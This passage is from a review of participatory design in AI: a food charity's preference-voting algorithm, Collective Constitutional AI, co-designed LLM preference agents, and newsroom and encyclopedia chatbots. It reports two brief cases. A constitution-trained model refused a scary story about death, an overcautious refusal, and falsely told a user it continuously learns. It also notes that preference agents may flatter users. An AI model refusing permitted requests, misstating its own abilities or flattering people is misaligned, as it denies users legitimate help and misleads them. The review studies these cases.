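Each participant then spent an hour answering 40 to 50 questions of the same kind. A screen described two potential recipients, generated at random, and the participant chose which one should get the food. From these choices the researchers estimated how much weight the person gave to each factor. In their model, a recipient with characteristics *x*₁ to *x*ₙ has this value for the participant:

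*u*(*x*) = *β*₁*x*₁ + … + *β*ₙ*x*ₙ + *ε*

The *β*s are the person's weights. The last term, *ε*, is random noise from a bell curve, which allows for people being inconsistent. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the probability that the person chooses recipient *x* over recipient *z* is

Φ([*β*₁(*x*₁ − *z*₁) + … + *β*ₙ(*x*ₙ − *z*ₙ)] / √2)

where Φ(*t*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *t*. Training looks for the weights that best fit the choices the participant made.

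Suppose a volunteer's weights are 2 for poverty and −3 for travel time, with both factors scaled from 0 to 1. One pantry is 30 minutes away in a very poor area (poverty 0.8, travel 0.5) and has a value of 0.1 before noise. Another is 12 minutes away in a fairly prosperous area (poverty 0.2, travel 0.2) and has a value of −0.2. The difference is 0.3, so the model predicts she would choose the pantry in the poorer area about 58 per cent of the time.

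Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rule, giving points for each factor. A researcher tested the fitted model and the handwritten rule on 50 new pairs and went through the cases where either had failed to predict the participant's choice. The participant then picked the one that represented them better, without knowing which was which. Ten picked the fitted model and five picked their own rule. For the 14 people with complete results, the fitted models predicted 83 per cent of the new choices on average and the handwritten rules 78 per cent. One fitted model predicted only 56 per cent, little better than chance.

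A man from a shelter chose his own rule, which predicted 76 per cent of his answers, over a fitted model that predicted 90 per cent, because he thought policy should come from principles and did not trust his case-by-case answers. People also seemed to want different things depending on whether they wrote a rule or compared pairs. One of the charity's employees favoured poorer areas when she wrote a rule, but gave more weight to travel time when she compared pairs, which reminded her of her daily work. She kept the model based on pairs. Either model could be said to represent her, so the researchers' choice of format affected the result before anyone voted.

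### The choice of voting rule

When a donation arrives, each of the 23 models ranks all the eligible recipients. Lee and colleagues combine the rankings with a Borda count. With *m* recipients, each model gives *m* − 1 points to its first choice, *m* − 2 to its second, and so on down to 0 for its last. The dispatcher sees the twelve recipients with the most points and makes the final decision.

Suppose five people with equal votes rank three pantries. Three of them rank A over B over C, and two rank B over C over A. The totals are:

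- A: 3 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 6
- B: 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7
- C: 3 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2

B gets the food. That is defensible because nobody ranks B last, while two of the five people rank A last. Choosing A would be equally defensible because the other three rank it first.

If C is closed that day, the same five people with the same opinions give A three points and B two, so the food goes to A. Whether C is open can therefore determine which of the other two pantries gets a donation. Something like this could happen in the charity's system, since the list of eligible recipients depends on which ones are open and what kind of food has come in.

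The voting rule is thus also a design decision. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of Stanford course slides, argues that every technical choice in learning from preferences is also a choice about fairness. In Pittsburgh the participants themselves chose how many votes each group would get. On average they gave 46 per cent to the charity's staff, 24 to recipient organisations, 19 to volunteers and 11 to donors. Because there were only three employees, each employee's model counted more than eight times as much as a donor's.

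The researchers chose the Borda count for its simplicity and mathematical guarantees. Participants generally liked it, and some called it democratic. But three had trouble thinking of an alternative, and one of them said, "I guess I don't know what the alternative way to do it would be". A ten-minute example with three pantries would have given them alternatives to compare.

### Fairer deliveries, on paper

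Lee and colleagues ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 donations from five months in 2018 and compared its first choices with what the dispatchers had done.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of donations between organisations (Gini index; 0 is equal, 100 means one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
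| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median income in the recipient's area | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Choosing recipients at random would have given a Gini index of 32, so the algorithm removed most of the avoidable inequality. The improvements on poverty and income were smaller. The trips also became shorter. Lee and colleagues suggest that dispatchers tended to remember organisations they had recently used, which left room to improve both fairness and distance. In a service that already planned its routes well, sending more food to poor areas would probably mean more driving.

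These figures come from a simulation that accounted for opening hours and the types of food each organisation could handle, but not everything that may constrain a dispatcher. In practice, a dispatcher could also pick the twelfth recommendation. The comparison also does not separate the effect of participation from that of having an algorithm. A programmer who had given sensible weights to poverty, distance and recent donations without consulting anyone might have obtained similar numbers. Testing such a formula on the same 1,760 donations would have taken little effort.

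The evidence that participation increased trust is more direct, though it comes from interviews with the people who stayed to the end. All of them said that involving several groups made the algorithm seem fairer. One donor said he considered it fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers, a reason that would not apply to a donor who had never met them.

The people who eat the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues say that these clients usually do not know where the food comes from and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. This is another case of human proxies, which matters here because the algorithm's main purpose was to decide whose needs came first.

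*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) still uses some of the participants' answers as test data, with 45 comparisons from each of 19 people. Seven years later, the charity presumably has different volunteers. Delgado and colleagues point out that when the people in a community keep changing, the best matching rule changes too.

### Choices that nobody offered

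A model of someone's preferences can be accurate and still miss what they most want, if that was never among the options. Robertson and Salehi (2020) argue this in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, using San Francisco's school assignment system as their example. From 2011 the school district let families rank as many of its 72 elementary schools as they liked, and an algorithm satisfied their preferences as far as places allowed. The district hoped for mixed classrooms and more equal access to good schools. By 2018 its board had voted to redesign the system, because families were unhappy and it was not achieving these aims. The algorithm used no machine learning, but like the charity's, it relied on people's rankings.

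Robertson and Salehi interviewed parents and studied the district's documents. Parents worked out their rankings as they toured schools, searched badly organised websites and asked other parents. White, well-off parents said that people in their social circle strongly preferred a few schools, which often had more white, well-off pupils.

A ranking also left out much of what families needed. A parent without a car could not use it to ask for a school bus route. The district's African American Parent Advisory Council wanted good programmes in poorer neighbourhoods, so that children would not have to leave their communities for them, but families could rank only the schools that existed. Satisfying individual families also did not produce the result the district wanted, since the schools would have remained heavily segregated even if every child had got their first choice. The district gave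 priority to children from areas with the lowest-performing schools, and most of these children got their first choice, yet many still enrolled in under-served schools.

Part of this criticism applies less to the charity's project, because most of its participants were judging what would be fair to others, while the parents were competing for places for their own children. Robertson and Salehi cite the project as an example of how preferences can help when the people involved have fairly equal power and resources. But its participants could not vote for more drivers, or for giving poor families money instead of surplus bread.

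Lee and colleagues agreed with the more general complaint that numbers lose nuance, but replied that an algorithm needs numerical inputs, so somebody has to produce them. This is a good argument for involving people in producing the numbers once there is going to be an algorithm, but it has no bearing on whether there should be one.

Robertson and Salehi would also keep preferences. They suggest that families could weigh features such as distance and language programmes instead of ranking schools, give their views on the system's rules, and debate these together. They describe how technical work helped one debate in 2014, when a doctoral student, Matt Kasman, simulated a proposal to give local children higher priority than children from under-served neighbourhoods. The simulation showed that the change would make access less equal, and the policymakers rejected it. Only officials had this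 help, and Robertson and Salehi want families to be able to run and question such analyses too.

Feffer, Skirpan and colleagues (2023), in *From Preference Elicitation to Participatory ML*, examine the "leap" from collecting preferences to participatory design. They reviewed the literature, compared several methods and set out ten axes for evaluating participation by people without technical training. A single scale would be misleading for a project like the charity's, because its participants had an unusually direct effect on an algorithm but included none of the people meant to receive the food.

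Preference elicitation can also support discussion instead of replacing it. The charity's employees had assumed that volunteers cared mainly about short drives. When the researchers showed everyone the average model for each group, one employee saw that volunteers gave travel time less weight than she had expected, and wondered whether she had been listening only to those who complained. A volunteer learned that the staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food, and trusted the charity less as a result. Both had learned about the other group, which is close to what participatory design means by mutual learning. The models would have been useful for this even if they had never been used for voting.

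### A constitution from a thousand Americans

The charity needed models of 23 people, but a company that trains a chatbot for the general public cannot hold five sessions with each user. It can instead ask a sample of users for rules. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried this with the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco organisation. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment.

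It builds on a training method called Constitutional AI, in which developers write a list of principles, the constitution. During training, a language model picks which of two possible answers better fits a principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". The developers use these choices in place of some human ratings to adjust the chatbot. Since the principles are in ordinary language, people with no technical training can write them.

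The researchers recruited 1,002 adults who matched the United States population in age, gender, income and region. They included only people who had read about or discussed generative AI, because pilots without this filter had produced a lot of spam. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements. They later removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything they judged a constitution could not achieve, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". Of the 1,127 statements submitted, 275 remained.

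Software then sorted the participants by their votes into two opinion groups, of 708 and 386 people. To select statements with support in both, the researchers multiplied the estimated shares of agreement:

GAC(*s*) = P(agree with *s* | group A) × P(agree with *s* | group B)

Group-aware consensus (GAC) multiplies together the share of each group that agrees with a statement. If 95 per cent of group A and 50 per cent of group B agree, the statement scores 0.475, even though about 79 per cent of all participants support it. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, which meant a cut-off of 0.723. They then merged similar statements by hand and rewrote them as instructions, which left 75 principles.

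About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it described behaviour to encourage more often than behaviour to avoid.

### What changed in the model

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the data, settings and random seeds. Few studies of participation have such a clean comparison. The two models performed about equally well on two tests of capability. The Public model scored 72.3 per cent on a broad test of knowledge, and the Standard model scored 72.4 per cent. On school mathematics, they scored 85.6 and 85.2 per cent respectively.

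The Public model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of social stereotypes, with a comparatively large improvement for disability. The test uses questions that cannot be answered from the information given, to see whether the model falls back on a stereotype. Huang and colleagues suggest that the principle on accessibility may explain the result for disability. On political questions, the Public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to those of Americans of every political leaning, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often.

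Human raters found the two models about equally helpful. They saw a small difference in harm, but its direction is unclear because the paper calls the measure harmlessness in its text and harmfulness in its table. The 22-point gap corresponds to one model winning about 53 per cent of the comparisons, so it hardly matters in practice.

The experiment shows that changing the constitution changed the model. It is weaker evidence that public participation reduces bias, because it tested only one constitution of each kind. Anthropic's staff could also have written a principle about disability themselves, although the idea of including one came from the public.

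Some principles had effects that their supporters may not have expected. One favoured the "least scary" response, and the Public model refused a request for a scary story about death. Another favoured responses that show "learning from mistakes and improvement". Asked whether it could learn new things, the Public model answered that it was "designed to continuously learn and improve" and that more data made it smarter. The Standard model correctly said that it could not. Huang and colleagues present the exchange as a sign that the Public model reflects its principle, but the model also told a user something false, even though its constitution repeatedly calls for honesty.

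Two of the researchers had written prompts to bring out such differences, so the examples do not show how often the differences occur. Nobody measured how closely the model followed its principles overall, and *C3AI* (2025), a paper on writing and evaluating constitutions, notes that nobody had yet investigated this for individual principles. Participants also voted on principles without seeing how each one would change an answer. Huang and colleagues recommend showing participants examples in future, which would bring the process closer to the prototype trials that participatory design has always relied on.

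### What the consensus filter left out

The median statement scored 0.70, just below the cut-off, so at least half of the 275 statements were left out of the constitution. Some of the excluded statements had little support in either group, such as the proposal that AI should be an ordained minister. Others divided the two groups. Huang and colleagues give two examples, both from the researchers' own starting list: that AI should put the common good before individual rights, and that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare.

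Leaving out both statements does not make the model neutral between them. Someone who asks whether a town may force a farmer to sell land for a flood barrier will still get an answer or a refusal, determined by the rest of the training, but readers of the constitution can no longer see the disagreement. Even the principles that remain in the constitution can conflict, for example when the most helpful answer is not the kindest, and Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve such cases.

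*Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024), a comment on similar projects that OpenAI had funded, questions the search for consensus and suggests that values may become less useful for deciding what to do as they become more universal. Nearly everyone wants a chatbot to be honest and kind, and both qualities appear several times in the public constitution. Huang and colleagues found little disagreement and take this as a hopeful sign of common ground, but it may partly reflect how general the statements were.

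*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes a different criticism, that the process involves a kind of majority rule. This is only partly right. The smaller group could block anything it disliked, because a statement needed the support of more than 72 per cent of each group. But the filter protects only the groups that the software finds. If a religious minority made up 5 per cent of each group and all its members rejected a statement that everyone else accepted, the statement would still score 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and pass easily.

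There are practical reasons to use the filter. Training on two contradictory principles would push the model toward conflicting behavior, and a company can more easily justify a rule that almost everyone accepts. Huang and colleagues also argue that people are less likely to reject a constitution if it contains little that their group opposes.

A constitution could still record disagreements without turning each side into a training rule. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes marking a provision as "contested" when people still disagree in good faith after deliberation and their views vary with their social position. The document would give a main wording and one or more minority wordings, and the people in charge would review them regularly. On a contested point, a model could set out the range of reasonable positions or leave the decision to a person. The paper argues for keeping the minority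 wordings because nobody can check whether one group has captured a constitution that "stores only winners".

The Recursive Public also tried to keep disagreement visible. The project was led by the think tank Chatham House and vTaiwan, a Taiwanese initiative for public deliberation. According to *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale*, the project's team used language models to group related statements by theme and displayed all of them in a diagram. vTaiwan's representatives said they use such statements only as the starting point for in-person negotiations, which are harder to turn into training data and would have taken far longer than an online vote.

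### Agents that people trusted too much

A researcher can also give a language model a description of one person and ask it to answer as that person would, instead of estimating weights from dozens of choices. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) tested what happens when people help write their own descriptions. The study was about home energy use, where such agents might one day choose tariffs or decide when to charge a car.

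Twelve people in Britain completed a survey about their values, personality, home and finances. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, turned each person's answers into a description, which the participant corrected and extended in an interview of about an hour. One man wanted his description to include his health condition, in case the agent told him to turn down the heating. A woman said she would rather be cold and have beautiful windows. Participants then answered three questions about energy policy and compared their answers with the agent's. If the answers differed too much, Fell used the participant's comments to update the description and ran the question again.

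People enjoyed the process. In a later survey, ten of the twelve strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, one somewhat agreed and one strongly disagreed. The survey also included new energy scenarios, which Fell put to the agents separately.

The agents' answers matched some people's almost completely and others' hardly at all. Opposite answers were rare, but moderate disagreement was common. The agents never chose a neutral answer, as people sometimes did, and they expressed "strong" views more often. On numerical questions, people's answers varied widely, while the agents' clustered near the middle of the scale. On a proposal to slow down electric car charging when little renewable power was available, every participant who disagreed with their agent opposed the plan while the agent supported it. The participants worried about needing the car in an emergency,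 while the agents wrote about managing the grid.

The agents did best where the participants agreed with each other, as we would expect if the descriptions made little difference. Suppose all twelve agents support a proposal regardless of their descriptions. If eleven of the twelve participants also support it, eleven agents appear to represent their participants correctly, but if only six do, half the agents are wrong. A participant who sees only her own agent cannot tell whether its answer reflects her description or is the same answer every agent gives.

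### Why helping to build an agent might increase trust

Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine" and proposes several causes. The interviews tested only a few scenarios and usually ended on a success, because he kept refining the description when an answer was wrong. Nothing showed participants when the agent would fail. People also tend to accept vague statements as personal when told the statements are about them, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. Participants had watched their own corrections go into the description, which may have strengthened this effect.

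Participants may also have wanted the agent to succeed because they had helped to make it, just as people overvalue furniture they have assembled. They seemed to remember its successes more than its failures. The agents could also be flattering. One participant supported a cheap tariff for poor households only if it encouraged them to use power at certain times, so that they would not sit and watch television all day. The agent pointed out how hard this could be for those households. The participant said it had captured "everything that I would want", although it had contradicted the participant's original answer.

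In that case the person had moved towards the agent. Fell accepts that this may not be an error, since few people have firm opinions about energy tariffs and their answers can change from one week to the next. So the second survey cannot be a fixed standard of what they really thought. But changeable opinions would produce disagreements in both directions, and would not explain why twelve people's agents gave such similar answers.

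Twelve people are too few to show how common any of this is. Even if Fell had drawn them at random, ten out of twelve would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 52 to 98 per cent. He chose them for variety from an online panel, and all had used language models before and were willing to spend an hour talking about energy and AI. He also ran and analysed the study alone and used only one model.

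The main weakness is the lack of a comparison group, which a larger sample would not fix. If another twelve people had received a finished agent without helping to write it, they might have trusted it just as much. The trust would then come mostly from how well language models write, rather than from participation. Fell claims in his title only that participation "may" drive overtrust, and his explanations are reasonable hypotheses that he did not test separately.

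The food charity's project suggests a remedy. Before choosing a model, its participants saw how often each one had correctly predicted their answers to 50 new questions, and they went through the failures. If Fell's participants had seen their results in the second survey before rating their agents, some would probably have been less enthusiastic. Fell recommends making the limits clearer, checking agents continually, and perhaps restricting them to decisions where they have proved reliable. His participants were also cautious and wanted an agent that would at first only give advice. But several wanted one because they found tariffs tedious, and people who are bored by a subject may not check the advice closely.

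### Simulated participants in design research

The same technique can simulate participants for a design study, so researchers don't have to recruit anyone. Companies already sell synthetic personas for testing products. Some researchers give a language model a few demographic details, while others start from a long interview with a real person. Fell reports that the answers have come closer to people's own as models have improved. Simulated patients appeal to designers because they can test a hundred versions of a discharge letter at any hour, for very little money and without tiring anyone.

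The critics Fell cites raise two kinds of objection, the first about accuracy. Several studies have found that simulated people fit stereotypes of the groups they are supposed to represent and differ from one another less than real members do, partly because the training data come mostly from rich Western countries. Better models or more personal data might reduce this problem. The second objection would apply even to a perfect simulation. Agnew and colleagues argue that replacing people with simulations creates an illusion of involvement while silencing those with a real stake. A simulated nurse cannot refuse to use the tool, call in her union or remind the hospital a year later of what it promised.

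Involving people in making their own agents addresses some of this, since they can object to how the agents represent them. Participants did so when their agents' output implied that anyone who values fairness must support cheaper tariffs for the poor. Most were also happy for companies, researchers and government to use their agents later, provided they could opt out. Fell notes that this could produce agents based on real people who no longer control them. An electricity company that had consulted only the agents about slowing down car charging would have heard too little about people who might need to drive to hospital at night.

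Salminen and colleagues, whom Fell also cites, want simulations to add to research with people, not replace it. Designers could try out a questionnaire on simulated patients to find confusing wording before real patients see it. Designers should be much more careful about using simulated patients to choose between designs, because agents that never gave a neutral answer are unlikely to say they don't like any of the choices.

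## Co-design with large general-purpose models

The food charity's participants could shape an algorithm because researchers built it for one charity and one kind of decision. But when a hospital or newspaper buys access to a large language model, the supplier has already made many of the design decisions.

### The participatory ceiling

In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024) argue that people face a "participatory ceiling" when they try to shape a general-purpose model directly. Suresh had earlier worked on the feminicide alerts, where activists could get a small model retrained. Her team reviewed the ways outsiders take part in making general-purpose models and rated them on Delgado and colleagues' scale, which goes from consult to include to collaborate to own.

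| Method | What outsiders do | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | Crowdworkers or contractors pick the better of two answers, and developers use the choices to adjust the model | Consult in every respect |
| Public rule-making | Members of the public vote on principles or discuss how a model should behave | Include for the aims and the choice of participants, consult for what they can change and how they take part |
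| Red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model fail) | Invited experts look for weaknesses and may discuss them with the developers | Between consult and include, but only consult for what they can change |
| Work within one field, such as maternal health | Practitioners and community members write guidelines or help design tests | Mostly include |

Raters can only rate outputs, and they do so to meet goals the developer has set. Public rule-making goes further, and Anthropic trained a model on a constitution that a thousand Americans helped write. But those participants had no say in whether to build the model, what other data to train it on or where to use it. If a red team finds that a model gives dangerous advice about drug doses, the developer can still release it.

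Suresh and colleagues give two reasons for the ceiling on participation. First, developers have little incentive to share control. A company answers to its shareholders and has generally not been liable for what customers do with its product. Partnering with an advocacy group also gives outsiders an opening to criticise the company in public. Second, participation draws on people's knowledge of a particular setting, and a universal model isn't built for one. A teacher can predict which pupils in her class would copy an AI tutor's answers, but she can say little about whether a chatbot should put being respectful above conveying clear intentions.

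A law that made developers liable for harm would change their incentives, but a model meant for everyone would still lack a specific setting, even if a government or a community of volunteers trained it. Suresh and colleagues therefore regard the limit on participation as inherent. Their review supports only the narrower conclusion that developers had shared very little control by early 2024. They chose the examples to cover a range of approaches and rated them using their own judgement.

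Some decisions about a general-purpose model are also concrete for the people they affect. An illustrator can say whether a company may train on her drawings without having to imagine a distant scenario. UbuntuAI, one of the few projects in the review that came close to collaboration, starts from this question. It proposes that African artists together build a collection of their work, which developers would have to license and pay for. The project was still exploratory in 2024. Its participants had plenty of relevant knowledge but no way to make developers come to them.

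### Foundation, subfloor and surface

Suresh and colleagues propose moving most participation to two layers above the general-purpose model, which they call the foundation. The first layer, the subfloor, consists of resources that a whole field can share, such as datasets, further-trained models, tests and rules. Charities, local governments or unions would own it. The second layer, the surface, is a particular tool in a particular place.

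Their main example is software that listens to a medical consultation, transcribes it and summarises it for the patient's record. This example and two others, about journalism and banking, are hypothetical, but the team discussed each with someone who knew the field. The software has to handle many accents and dialects without introducing medical errors or stereotypes. The model's developer would struggle to work out how dialect, region, ethnicity and medical history interact, and a single clinic has too few recordings to do so.

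At the subfloor, patient organisations would pool their efforts. One in a mostly Black community might record speakers of African American Language and ask Black midwives which mistakes would do the most harm in maternity care. Another might collect the accents and idioms of Asian American immigrants and name mental health as a subject to check. Together they would train a shared speech model further and keep testing it for both sets of risks. At the surface, the patients and staff of each clinic would decide whether to use the software. If they did, they would add checks for their own patients and a way to opt out.

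Clinics that pool their checks can find mistakes that a single clinic would probably miss. Suppose 2 per cent of a clinic's consultations involve a certain dialect, and the software makes a serious mistake in a tenth of those. A clinic that checks 200 transcripts will see about four in the dialect. The chance that all four are free of serious mistakes is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, so the clinic will probably see no problem. Fifty clinics that combine their checks will have about 200 such transcripts and can expect to find about 20 serious mistakes.

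The subfloor partly answers Sloane and colleagues' objection that participation has to begin again in every new place, because a clinic that joins later can use the work others have already done. A subfloor also need not involve training a model. In the banking example, cardholders report payments that a fraud detector has wrongly declined, and working groups look for patterns of discrimination that no single customer could see.

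Suresh and colleagues also identify several dangers. A subfloor presented as representing all speakers of English would concentrate power again. If a summary leaves out an allergy, the developer, the patient organisations and the clinic could blame one another. The scheme also means more work for people who already have little power, and somebody has to pay for the recordings and tests every year.

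### A language model that newsrooms would own

Three of the same researchers then tried the idea with journalists. The project in *Ownership, Not Just Happy Talk* (Tseng, Young and colleagues, 2025) began with a senior product manager at a national news organisation who wanted to protect newsrooms' work from AI companies that copy it. The team planned to build a demonstration model from newsrooms' own articles, but realised it first had to find out under what conditions newsrooms would cooperate.

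The researchers interviewed 20 people for an hour each, including reporters, editors, executives and labour organisers. Halfway through each interview, the interviewee read an invitation to join a "Newsroom Tooling Alliance" that would create a language model for journalism. The researchers explained that the alliance did not exist and encouraged interviewees to point out its flaws.

Many interviewees distrusted the suppliers more than the technology. One recalled that Facebook had sent newsrooms a lot of free traffic and then suddenly changed direction, and thought AI companies might do the same. Another worked in a newsroom that had a policy against sharing information with commercial models, for fear of leaking copyrighted material.

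They also foresaw conflicts among themselves. A large publisher might earn more by licensing its archive to OpenAI than by pooling it with competitors. Members would have to agree whether a small local site gets as many votes as a newspaper chain. An interviewee at a unionised newsroom feared that the alliance could set workers against each other, because it would make commitments about revenue and training that the union might be negotiating at the same time.

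The resulting proposal is a cooperative of news organisations. Each member would choose which articles to contribute and receive a share of revenue based on the number and quality of those articles. The cooperative's data scientists would use the articles to further train an openly available model. Members would vote on how to use the model and check the results. If they voted for automatic sports reports, for example, they would check whether the scores were right and whether the reports described women athletes in terms as strong as those used for men. Journalists would run the steering committee, which would have seats for large publishers, small publishers and freelancers.

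The alliance would find it hard to keep its promise that members could withdraw their articles. It would record where each article came from so that it could find them, but deleting an article doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. The alliance would have to retrain the model without the article, or keep articles in a separate store that the model uses only when it answers a question. Suresh and colleagues mention the second method as a way to let writers opt out.

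Nobody has built this model, and Tseng and colleagues leave open whether it would do journalists' tasks as well as a commercial one. Some interviewees doubted that it would. The interviewees also had a fairly small part in the co-design, since they commented on the researchers' document and the researchers wrote the proposal. The interviews are still useful because they suggest that competition between newsrooms and the terms of ownership could end work on a shared model before anyone had to solve a technical problem.

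By April 2026 the immediate plans had become more modest. The Center for Technological Responsibility, Reimagination and Redesign's *Flipping the Script on AI in Newsrooms* (2026) reports on a workshop that much of the same team held with about 40 journalists, researchers and organisers. They discussed LibreChat, a free chat interface that a newsroom can connect to its own archive and give its own instructions, as a more practical option than an independent model. Newsrooms would control the interface, the archive and the instructions, but somebody else would still make the model. Purpose-built models might follow once newsrooms were better organised. That order makes sense because newsrooms that can't agree on instructions for a shared chat interface are unlikely to agree on how to train a model.

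### Twelve rules for an encyclopedia

In *Editorial Alignment*, Enni, Bilstrup and colleagues (2026) had a working product to change, a chatbot that their partner, a Nordic online encyclopedia, was developing to answer readers' questions from its articles. They held two workshops with four senior editors at each, and three editors attended both.

Before the first workshop, in late 2025, the project team had decided that the chatbot would answer only from the encyclopedia, decline questions that didn't belong there, and prioritize the most relevant material over complete coverage. At the workshop, the editors worried about outdated articles and a tone too academic for young readers. They had a clear idea of the right tone but could not express it as rules for a developer.

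The second workshop, in spring 2026, therefore began with editing. The editors received 20 real exchanges between readers and a prototype, and each corrected three as they would correct an article. In one, a reader asked about train departures, and the prototype's answer put the history and geography of the stations before the fact that it couldn't help. The editors wanted the conclusion first. They judged another answer, about a form of neurodivergence, to be accurate but so brief that it might reinforce prejudice.

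Next the researchers showed the editors four answers they had generated in deliberately provocative styles, including a chummy one for middle-school pupils and one full of emojis. The editors could correct an answer only if the correction followed from a rule on their list, and otherwise had to change the list. They reacted strongly against answers that addressed the reader as "you" or included guesses about what the reader already knew. None of them had managed to put a rule against such answers into words before. The typographers who showed UTOPIA's designers how to crop a picture had not managed to put their rule into words either.

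The editors produced five values and twelve rules. Among other things, an answer should open with a summary, define essential concepts, take its examples only from the encyclopedia, and avoid figurative language and direct address. The team rebuilt the chatbot's answers to match, mainly by controlling the instructions and documents the model receives with each question and by forcing the output into a fixed structure. The answers now read more like short encyclopedia entries than like conversation.

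These techniques don't change the supplier's training of the model, and they suit some rules better than others. Software can require an opening summary, but it can less easily check whether an answer talks down to the reader. The model's standard for condescension depends largely on training in which the editors had no part. The researchers prioritized changes that mattered to the editors and that the techniques handled well, so the order in which they addressed the editors' wishes depended partly on the technology. Enni and colleagues do not report how often the new answers follow the rules.

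The editors' own managers also limited them. Management owns the project, cares more than the editors do about reaching young and less educated readers, and can drop any rule without the editors' approval. Enni and colleagues conclude that the editors had influence but no power, and recommend making editors co-owners, protecting the rules like a constitution, and repeating the workshop regularly.

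Giving editors more power would not necessarily serve readers, who took no part. One editor thought it was acceptable for an encyclopedia to require some work from its readers, but a 14-year-old who gives up on a formal answer and asks a commercial chatbot instead might disagree.

An institution can also decide against releasing a chatbot when it cannot repair the underlying model. Enni and colleagues report that Store Norske Leksikon, a Norwegian encyclopedia, built a chatbot but chose not to launch it because the available models made up too much.

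### What people ask to control

The editors knew what a good answer looked like, but many people who get a general-purpose tool at work don't know what they could ask it to do. Chen, Chen and colleagues encountered this problem in *Configuring AI for Exploratory Learning* (2026), when they asked educators in one Midwestern American city how AI might help pupils explore careers. In early trials, open questions produced little, because the educators understood their pupils' needs but not what AI could do. Storyboards made this clearer, but the educators' ideas then stayed close to the examples.

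In the main study, with 15 educators, the researchers used a five-minute video and a digital board with movable cards. They compared an AI system to a restaurant, where customers, servers and kitchen staff have different roles that depend on each other. Participants could then make separate decisions about what the AI should do, what information it should use and who should see the results.

Their designs mostly concerned what happens to information about a pupil. Suppose a girl clicks quickly through a simulation of a nurse's day because she wants to finish. The AI might conclude that she is interested in nursing, remember this, offer her more hospital jobs next time and inform her counsellor. The educators wanted control over each of these steps. One teacher asked for a timeline showing when the AI drew a conclusion about a pupil's interests. They disagreed about memory. A principal wanted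 the AI to remember pupils' choices, while a teacher of younger children rejected storing them because of school data rules. A third educator suggested that pupils download a record and bring it to the next session, though he admitted this might be a nuisance.

A developer can enforce many of these choices exactly, because they concern the software around the model. If the school's software passes nothing from one session to the next, the model cannot use last week's answers, however its supplier trained it. But instructing the model to avoid premature conclusions about a pupil only makes such conclusions less likely.

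Because the study involved no pupils and no working tool, it cannot show whether a teacher with 170 pupils, as one participant had, would ever look at the timelines. Participants also designed with possibilities the researchers had shown them, and Chen and colleagues tracked which ideas came up before the video and which only afterwards.

Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026), in *Gradual Voluntary Participation*, interviewed ten people at a local newsroom in continental Europe. The journalists wanted a say in the rules, such as what AI may be used for, when to tell readers about it and who answers for a mistake, but had little interest in the technical configuration of tools. Eight of the ten attached conditions to taking part, and several wanted participation to count as working time. Some would have liked to talk directly to AI companies, while others considered that somebody else's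 job.

Sorrentino and colleagues respond with a framework in which people choose how deeply and how widely to get involved, and can change their minds. The options form a grid. One axis runs from defining policy through shaping procedures and co-design to building lasting shared arrangements, and the other from a single newsroom to groups of newsrooms, the whole industry and the public. A reporter could spend weeks improving a summarising tool and ignore industry politics, or do the opposite. The framework also includes five principles: recognising contributions without coercing anyone, continually reviewing shared values, offering training when people need it, preserving editors' authority over the AI's output, and making decisions traceable.

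This takes people's workload seriously. But the grid assigns policy relatively shallow participation, although policy was what the journalists most wanted to influence. And although participation is voluntary, a court reporter who skips the meetings because she has a deadline will still have to work with whatever her more enthusiastic colleagues chose. Sorrentino and colleagues illustrate the framework with an invented newsroom and acknowledge that it has no way to enforce what people agree.

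### The right size for a decision

These projects support the doubt Moats and Ganguly raise in *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* about whether values that everyone shares can guide decisions. Their paper comments on OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI, a 2023 programme that paid outside teams to develop ways of gathering the public's views on how AI should behave. Suresh and colleagues found a related weakness in such projects, many of which produced statements of what people believed without specifying what a developer should do with them.

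Almost anyone would agree that a chatbot should be respectful, but the encyclopedia's editors took this to mean never addressing the reader directly, while a primary-school teacher might find such answers cold. A national vote on respect would not have settled what it meant for either of them. Within one institution, people could look at an actual answer and say what was wrong with it.

A workshop at an encyclopedia cannot decide whether a company may train on novelists' books, what it should pay the people who rate answers, or whether its model should help someone make a poison. These decisions affect people far outside any customer's organisation, so local participation can replace only part of what Democratic Inputs was trying to do. A subfloor might cover more of it, if a whole profession could bargain with a developer that would ignore a single newspaper.

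### New design materials or someone else's settings

Participants now have several ways to change what a general-purpose model does for them without rebuilding it.

| Means | What participants can decide | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Tone, structure, when to refuse or call a person | The model may not follow them |
| Reference documents | Which sources it should use | It may misread them or add to them |
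| Fine-tuning (further training on local examples) | Which examples of good work it learns from | Takes data and specialists, and much of the original training remains |
| Surrounding software | What it stores, who sees it, what a person must approve | Doesn't make the answers better |
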